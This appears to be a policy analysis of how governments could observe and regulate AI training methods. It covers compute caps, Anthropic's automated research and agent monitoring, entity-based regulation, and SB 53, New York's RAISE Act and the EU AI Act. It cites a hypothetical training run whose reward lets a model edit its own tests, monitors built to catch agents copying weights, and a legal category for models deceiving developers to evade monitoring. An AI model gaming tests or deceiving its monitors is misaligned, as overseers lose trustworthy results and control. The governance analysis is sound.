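Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on computing power. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap on total operations set at the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Eight H100s fit in one server and draw less than six kilowatts. The American rule on remote access starts at about 750 H100s, and the threshold for reporting clusters under Executive Order 14110 was far higher, so neither would have detected a laboratory of that size.

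A cap on operations and a cap on hardware stop different methods. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to develop. Most of the nine perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to check that it still learned. But several of the nine needed hundreds of chips for a short test, so a hardware cap would have stopped them even though a cap on operations would not.

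The result for eight H100s rests on incomplete data. Barnett's appendix gives hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 13 of those 23 are clearly under the cap. The other 13 innovations look much more demanding, since ten of them took more than 10²² FLOP, compared with only two of the 23. If none of these 13 fit under the cap, the share that researchers could have developed falls from about half to a little over a third. On the other hand, a team can run a few chips for longer. Eight H100s would need about a year and a half to repeat the experiments behind multi-head latent attention.

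Barnett lists other gaps. Papers rarely report failed experiments, so the researchers probably used more computation than the estimates show. But they had little reason to economise, and under a cap they would have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner. The study also leaves out post-training and everything that closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic invented but did not publish.

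Proving that a method works at scale can take far more computation than inventing it. Barnett counted the computation in the paper that introduced each method, and few of those papers included large tests. A developer would be reckless to stake a frontier training run on a method that had worked only in small models, especially since the benefit of some methods depends on scale. The extra computation makes these later tests easier to detect, although an outsider would see only that a cluster was busy, not which method was being tested.

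The development of new training methods may become easier to detect as it uses more computing power. Among innovations that took a significant amount of computation, the FLOP used to develop them grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, which is above the American remote-access threshold. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow the development of new methods. The 2028 estimate extrapolates from a few dozen papers and assumes that researchers will keep using computing power as freely as they have.

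### People, code and papers

Research leaves traces other than electricity use, because someone has to think of the method, write the code, run the experiments and persuade colleagues that the results are real.

Publications are the easiest of these traces to follow, and Barnett's catalogue depends on them. He classifies 29 of the 36 innovations as coming from industry, so most of what he counted is work that companies chose to publish and could have withheld. A regulator that relied on papers would know most about the developers that were already open, and would learn about a closed developer's methods late or never.

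Skilled people are harder to hide than methods. The few engineers who have run training across thousands of chips change employers, talk to one another and sometimes object in public. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Investigators can question such people, but a former employee may know only one part of the work, remember it badly or be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

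Code and experiment logs are the most exact evidence of how a model was trained. For Run A and Run B, the dozen lines that left the tests unguarded would normally be in a code repository, with the date and the name of whoever added them. The developer holds those files and decides how long to keep them, unless a law requires otherwise.

Inside access can reveal much more about training than outsiders can observe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's research, with access to internal data, staff and benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had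 not caused this, so even perfect monitoring of computation on every chip would have missed the cause. Anthropic had also trained three models between July and October that it had not released.

METR's figures cover one company and depend on which models the trend includes. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, notes that adding other companies' models lowers the figure from 1.9 to 1.4. The public can't resolve the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

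Anthropic had already described the speed-up in a Risk Report that August. The public version described the gain from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The two versions are consistent, but the public one gave readers a different impression of how close the company was to a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

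### Research done by AI agents

Companies now delegate much of this research to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own use of agents, rating its work on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude worked at this level for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

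All these figures are self-reported, and Claude produced the ratings from internal records. Anthropic compared the ratings with its employees' judgements. Globaia reports that Claude and staff chose exactly the same level 59% of the time, while two employees rating the same task did so only 35% of the time. This agreement doesn't show that the scale measures the right thing, and no outsider chose the tasks or the records.

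AI agents can leave a fuller record of their work than people do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action beforehand. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. Another system read the transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, of which around 50 reached a human. An inspector with access to these logs could reconstruct an experiment in more detail than most scientists could from memory.

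The inspector would still depend on the company to have kept the logs and to hand over all of them. Anthropic built its monitors to catch things like an agent copying the model's weights, or signs that agents are pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. If an agent changed a reward because an engineer asked it to, the monitors probably wouldn't flag it, even if the change broke a training rule. A regulator would need its own searches, and most likely its own AI tools, to find such a change among a billion decisions.

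As AI agents do more of the research, fewer people see it happen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project from April 2026 in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Over 800 hours of combined running time, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents' computation cost around $18,000, and their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In an ordinary laboratory, an investigator could ask several people why the team had tried one method and dropped another, but in this project much of that reasoning was in transcripts.

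Remarks by Anthropic's own staff, quoted in the same essay, support this. One employee recalled that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and that each request created "a little mutual awareness". People now take those requests to Claude. Another said that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The company selected these anecdotes, but if they are typical, an engineer's testimony about a training run will be less informative than it used to be.

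Thirty thousand agents also need many chips, so automated research can use far more hardware than Barnett's eight H100s. The extra hardware may not make the research easier to notice, because from outside the building, agents doing research look much like agents serving customers, and a project costing $18,000 would not stand out in any large data centre.

### Limits that the developer can lift

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of rules for developing dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, and it needed no regulator's permission to do so. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*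 (2026).

A few months later, Anthropic argued against pausing alone. It said that if one company stopped, another would take the lead and little else would change. It added that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. But it doubted that anyone could verify this yet, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and their inputs have many other uses.

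That argument is serious and may well be right about a pause by one company, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop. Competition was the most predictable pressure on the pledge, and outsiders can't rely much on a restriction that gives way to it. Companies still pause work voluntarily, as OpenAI did with some training in 2026, but they also decide when to resume.

Anthropic's pause pledge was easy to reverse, but the company publishes its policy, so anyone could compare the old text with the new. Most limits inside a developer are software settings, such as a cap in the training code, a permission on a server or the sensitivity of a monitor. Whoever administers the system can change these in minutes without outsiders knowing.

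Voluntary access for outsiders has the same weakness. Globaia notes that METR's assessment was also meant to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that part before METR reached a conclusion.

Licences bind people outside the company, but they work only if users comply or the developer is willing to sue. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that safeguards inside open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are not secure either, because further training can remove them.

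### Disclosures that nobody can take back

Published methods and released weights are easy to observe but hard to withdraw. A government can order a paper on a better optimiser to be taken offline, but people who have read it will still know how the optimiser works. The United States faced this problem decades ago when it tried to control exports of encryption software.

Released weights spread in much the same way. By 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and Gomes notes that its users increasingly upload modified versions as well as downloading the originals. Free tools let people run compressed versions on home computers, where cloud providers can't monitor them. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after releasing a model can take down its own copy and ask others to do the same. A regulator can realistically order a developer to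 delete a model if the only copies are still on the developer's servers.

This makes visibility harder to achieve, because the obvious remedy for secrecy is publication, which can't be undone. Anthropic gave this as one reason for redacting METR's report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also said that the information was commercially sensitive. An outsider can't tell how much of the redaction served each purpose.

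A regulator can reduce the conflict by receiving information in confidence first and deciding later whether to publish it, since publication can't be undone. Until then, the public has to trust whoever has read the evidence. Confidential copies can also leak, and every extra reader adds to that risk.

### How far hardware limits hold

Hardware controls have some of the same weaknesses as controls on training methods and software. Gomes recounts that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. Governments can also loosen export limits, as the United States did for H200-class chips in January 2026. Some controls described as hardware, including Nvidia's tracking tool, are partly software.

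Hardware limits tend to fail more gradually than software limits. Smugglers have to move every chip, and each shipment gives customs officers another chance to find one. A stolen shipment provides only the chips in it, while a stolen training method works on every chip its new owner has or later buys. Investigators can also estimate how many chips have gone missing, but nobody can count the copies of a file.

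Gomes argues that restrictions can reduce visibility. If governments limit access to models without offering a supervised alternative, he expects users to turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where nobody can audit them. As partial support, he cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey concerns the use of models rather than their training. The few companies that train frontier models would find it much harder to hide, because they have large data centres and well-known staff. The argument applies more strongly to small developers working with open weights, who could move their work to another country or stop reporting it.

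Gomes would build safeguards into the chips, so that weights could circulate while the hardware checked how people used them. Most of the stronger mechanisms of this kind still need research, and making a limit hard to remove also makes it hard to correct. Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice to count only pre-training computation looked sensible at the time. If manufacturers had built that definition permanently into their chips, the chips would not count reinforcement learning now, and replacing them would take years. Rules that are easy to withdraw have an advantage while nobody knows which methods will matter in two years.

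Governments can misuse that flexibility too. When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he also ended its requirement to report large computing clusters, and no better rule replaced it. But a law can let regulators correct a rule without letting developers lift it. For example, it could let a company tighten its own training limits at once but require a regulator's consent before the company loosens them.

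## Laws that apply to the developer instead of the model

A legislature must decide which companies to cover before it can control how they loosen their own training limits. Most frontier AI laws cover developers of models above a compute threshold. Entity-based regulation instead selects companies by characteristics such as research spending, and can then cover their security, staff and unpublished methods as well as their finished models.

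*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for laws that apply to the developer instead of the model. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House's science and technology office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They separate a law's trigger, which determines who must comply, from its substance, which is what those companies must do. They are fairly confident that the trigger should depend on the company, but they are much less sure about the substance and say they may disagree with each other about it.

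### Triggers tied to a model or a use

Like other critics, Ball and Ramakrishnan complain that compute thresholds miss efficient models. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

They also point out that such a threshold is hard to draft. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, legislators have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after its release, they have to decide whether all the computation its customers use counts as training. A harder case arises if a model above the threshold discovers a better architecture and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide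 whether the law covers the new model too, and whether it matters how much people contributed to the discovery. This example was speculative in 2025, but by August 2026 Anthropic rated Claude as leading about a quarter of the company's AI research.

Legislators could answer all these questions, but American states might answer them differently, so one state's law might cover a model that another's does not. Developers would also have a reason to keep their models just under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that regulators would then spend scarce time auditing operation counts, with no matching gain in safety.

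A law could instead apply to developers whose models have a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive. But if finding deception brought a company under regulation, the company would have a reason not to test for it. The public still depends on developers to do most of this testing.

Some dangers don't come from any single model's properties. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret so poorly that a foreign government steals it and trains its own powerful models. The developer might fail to vet new staff or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, such as a skilled autonomous agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weak model that has it.

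Regulating how people use models has other problems. A tendency to deceive would arise in training, and the people who use the model can rarely detect or correct it. Laws about uses also cover far more people. Texas's HB 1709, a bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems influenced decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed both, because the site's algorithm helps determine who sees the advertisement. They may exaggerate how broadly courts would have read the bill, but any law about uses applies to a very large number of users, while five to ten American firms were developing frontier systems when they wrote.

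### A trigger based on spending

American law regulates banks and insurers largely as companies, and medicines largely as products. A drug takes years to develop, and its maker can seldom make it more dangerous once it has shipped, but a bank can make a safe product risky overnight by mismanaging the rest of its business. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, because its products change quickly and a fault in one part of a developer can spread to others. For example, a misaligned model might help train its successors or monitor the company's security.

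Their sample statute defines covered research as any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on broad data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing wide-ranging intellectual ability. It defines a covered developer as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on that research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing power, or combine spending with a compute threshold.

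A spending total includes failed runs, experiments and salaries, so a developer can't reduce it by moving computation from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or from a student model to its teacher. Counting planned spending would let the law cover a company before it begins a large training run. Spending is also easier to observe than a training method because it leaves invoices, payroll records and tax records.

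The total still needs accounting rules. A company that buys chips one year and uses them for four could report the whole price at once or spread it over the four years, and a cloud provider could charge its own laboratory very little for computing time. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that narrow rules, such as those that exclude discarded branches of development, let developers leave much of their work out of the count.

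A law that covers a company can require reports without defining a "new model". Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models they are training, storing or deploying. Between reports, a developer might have to disclose any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or risk, including a decision to use a new form of training or algorithmic design. This requirement would come closer to regulating training methods than anything in the American state laws.

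A reporting requirement would probably not catch the difference between Run A and Run B, the two training runs that differed only in whether the reward guarded against a model editing its own tests. Leaving out that safeguard, a dozen lines of code, would look like a small engineering choice, so the company wouldn't report it as a major decision. The result would appear in a periodic report only if the company had noticed it.

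Algorithmic secrets are a better fit for entity-based rules. A law listing the methods that developers must protect would be hard to write in advance, and foreign governments might use the list to choose what to steal. An entity-based law could instead require a developer to control access to its unpublished methods, screen the staff who handle them and report thefts. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not draft such rules, and they say it isn't obvious how to regulate these practices, or whether to do so at all. They describe possible duties ranging from simple disclosure to the kind of continuous inspection that nuclear plants face.

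### The triggers now in law

No American law uses their spending trigger. The states have instead combined a compute threshold with a company's revenue. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer", which has more duties, is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

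The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also covered some distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and amendments in March 2026 replaced the bill's definitions of covered developers and models with California's.

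| Law or proposal | Computation | Test of the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP; the developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk | None | Enacted |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, for the fuller duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | More than 10²⁶ and $100 million in computing costs, or certain distilled models | More than $100 million spent in total on computing power for frontier models | Replaced |
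| New York RAISE Act, amended | As in California | As in California | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Proposal |

The revenue test keeps the number of fully regulated companies small even as more models cross the compute threshold. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will come from the same few companies.

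Revenue is a poor measure of AI research. A laboratory funded by investors can have almost no revenue, while a supermarket chain with a modest AI team would easily pass the revenue test. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. It can only recommend changes to the legislature, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself.

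### What SB 53 requires

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Neither version has to describe the training data, architecture, reward or amount of computation.

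A large developer must also publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and governs itself. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore drop a promise like Anthropic's former pledge to pause without a regulator's approval, but if the promise was in its framework, it would have to tell the public.

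California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This partly fills the gap left by laws that apply only when a product reaches the market. But the state sees only a summary of what the company chose to assess, and the summary covers the risks of using the model and need not explain how the company trained it.

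All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
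- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The list does not include theft of a training method, and it includes theft of weights only if someone is hurt. A model that edited its tests in Run B would fall under the last item only if it also deceived its developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Most reward errors would not meet that standard.

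Employees may be a better source of information about training. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" who report violations, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

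The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The engineer who wrote Run B's reward might well not be covered. That engineer could still report a breach of the Act under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, but leaving tests unguarded would not in itself be a breach.

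The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The Act does not let officials inspect training code, order a change to a reward or stop a training run. Developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe the type of information removed and keep the originals for five years.

California may go further. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations for more legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

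### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of the duties in California's law but has no whistleblower protections. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and places the responsible office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers as companies.

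A large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew it at least every two years. A privately held developer has to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Large developers also share the cost of running the regulator's office. The fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, but the filings will give the regulator a list of companies, owners and contacts.

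New York's office can also make rules, and may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could try to use this power to ask about training methods without a new statute. The Act is not yet in force, so nobody knows how broadly the office or the courts will interpret it.

Illinois's law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, covers the same developers. It differs from the other two mainly in requiring annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Several bipartisan federal proposals would create mandatory duties, but none had become law as of November 2026, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Maldonado reports that one House draft, the Great American AI Act, defines a frontier model the same way the states do.

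### Three developers under three triggers

Three hypothetical developers show how much it matters what triggers a law. A large firm has efficient methods, so its biggest model took only 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A small firm trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A privately funded laboratory used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sells almost nothing. None belongs to a larger company, and all three offer their models in the EU and California.

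| Developer | Revenue | Yearly AI research | EU threshold | SB 53 | Spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm, 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $30 billion | $4 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small firm, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $40 million | $120 million | Yes | No | No |
| Private laboratory, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $20 million | $1.2 billion | Yes | Basic duties only | Yes |

The EU threshold covers all three, although the small firm could try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. SB 53 imposes its full duties on none of them, because a developer must have both high revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The large firm meets only the revenue condition, and the laboratory meets only the model condition.

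The laboratory would have to report incidents and protect covered employees. It would also have to publish a transparency report when it released its model, but not if it kept the model for private use. It would not need a safety framework or have to send the state summaries of internal risk. The Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the attorney general could not use them if the laboratory failed to report an incident. New York's amended law would also exempt the laboratory from the fuller duties and the civil penalties, but would not protect its employees.

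The laboratory's spending is only slightly above the $1 billion trigger. At the speed Meta achieved with its H100s, the final run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 210 million chip-hours and cost about $420 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A laboratory that spent less than $580 million on salaries and experiments could train the same model and stay under the trigger. A law that applied to anyone above either 10²⁶ FLOP or $1 billion in spending would cover both the large firm and the laboratory, however little the laboratory spent.

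### Escape, evasion and advantage for large firms

The small firm escapes both SB 53 and the spending trigger, and efficiency gains will let developers of more capable models do the same. On the same assumptions about speed and price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, matching the resulting model would cost about $15 million after two years, or $1.4 million if it falls tenfold each year. A spending trigger aimed at the few largest developers would not cover a developer with that budget.

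Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, but reply that the leading companies will still pose distinctive risks, and that studying their systems helps a government prepare for what smaller developers will be able to do later. For the smaller developers, they admit that "we do not have any very good answer". If only a manageable number of firms could build a dangerous kind of system, a separate company-based regime might work. Otherwise they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty. California's legislature took a similar view, stating in SB 53 that smaller developers might one day require additional legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply is convincing if the purpose of a law is to learn about the frontier, but it offers little to a regulator trying to stop every developer whose model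 could help build a biological weapon.

A company could also divide its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar tactics in banking, bankruptcy and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tactics to be easier to counter in AI, because so few firms can claim to be at the frontier that any attempt to evade the law would be obvious. SB 53 already combines the revenue of companies under common control.

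The law is less clear about how to count computation split between companies. Read literally, it defines a frontier developer as a person who has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to cross the threshold. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a sister company uses another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, but neither company used that much. A court might well reject this way of avoiding the threshold. New York's law makes it harder by defining a person to include a group "acting in concert". Tests of common control can also miss looser partnerships, such as one in which a laboratory gets most of its money and chips from a technology giant with only a minority stake.

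Large firms might also gain from the rules, since they can afford compliance staff and lobbyists. A high threshold partly addresses this objection by exempting the start-ups that would struggle most with the costs, but large firms can still influence what the law requires. California's law lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, as Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). New York's amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum to count as large.

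Companies can support a law for good reasons as well as selfish ones. The advocacy group ARI (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Anthropic has said that competitive pressure makes a pause by one company ineffective, and a shared rule would reduce that pressure. SB 53 requires safety frameworks that the legislature says the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, so it mainly binds them to existing promises and brings slower companies up to the same standard. A duty to disclose training methods would hurt the leading companies more, because those methods are part of their advantage over competitors.

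## Duties to document training methods and ways to check the documents

The European Union already requires developers to disclose their training methods, though mostly in confidence. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. Most companies that place such a model on the EU market must document how they trained it. They have further duties if the model poses "systemic risk", the European Commission's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers and can demand the documents.

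### Notice of a large model

Under Article 51, the European Commission presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". The period can start before the model meets the condition because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computation in advance, according to *Recital 112* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

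Starting the two-week notice period early lets the Commission learn of a model much sooner. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over about 67 days, so it would have crossed 10²⁵ on the 18th day. If the two weeks began only then, the notice could arrive on day 32, with almost half the training done. But Meta fixed its compute budget before training, so on the natural reading of Article 52, a developer in its position would have to notify the Commission around the start of training or earlier.

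The notice has to show that the model meets the condition, so it has to describe the model's computation but not its training method. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, another law firm's copy of the Act, lists the criteria, which include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission could therefore designate a distilled or very efficient model that took little computation to train, if it learns of the model.

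### What the developer must write down

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to keep up-to-date technical documentation that covers training, testing and evaluation results. They have to give it to the AI Office or national authorities only on request.

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. In the copy from Better Regulation (2024), these include the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods and techniques, and the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions. The developer must also explain "what the model is designed to optimise for". The data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces a further item, the type and provenance of the training data. The list covers most of what makes up a training algorithm. California's SB 53 does not require developers to document any of these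 items.

How much a regulator learns depends on how detailed the documents are. The developers of Run A and Run B, whose rewards differed only in whether they guarded the tests, could both truthfully write that they had optimised their models to pass programming tests. A conscientious engineer on Run B might add, under "assumptions", that the reward relies on the model leaving the tests alone, and an alert official would then know what to ask. Because the annex asks for a description rather than the code, a vaguer answer would hide the difference between the two runs.

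Developers of open models don't have to provide the technical documentation if they publish the weights and information about architecture and usage under a free licence, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission can amend Annex XI as technology changes, so it could require more detail about rewards without new legislation.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, turns these duties into more specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

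The Code's transparency chapter contains a standard form on which developers describe the main stages of training, the important design choices and the reasons for them. Signatories promise to keep old versions of this documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. For each of these models, signatories promise to write a report that includes a high-level account of the training method, and to run tests at chosen points during development.

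Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* contains the legal duties behind that chapter. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from a model's "development".

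That word gives the regulator a basis for examining training methods. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission counts loss of control among the risks these developers must address. A reward that teaches a model to tamper with its tests arguably belongs in an assessment of that risk, even though the Act doesn't prohibit any particular reward.

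### From a question to a fine

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request a developer's documentation, or any additional information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A developer may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the Commission's AI Office can't assess compliance without reliable information about what models can do and how developers trained them.

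Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the provider's answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The article covers access through an API (the interface that customers' software uses) and access to source code.

The European Commission added detailed rules in July 2026. Its *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request a model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging of the officials' work. Otherwise, the developer could see which tests the officials had run and prepare its next model for those tests.

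However, all of this concerns access to "the model", and the regulation doesn't list training data, earlier checkpoints or experiment logs. "Source code" might mean only the code that runs the model, or also the code that trained it. Employee-level access would often cover both, and officials could instead request training records under Article 91, but a developer with a valuable algorithmic secret has good reason to challenge the broader reading in court. Under both articles, officials also make a request and set a deadline, which gives a dishonest developer time to alter its files.

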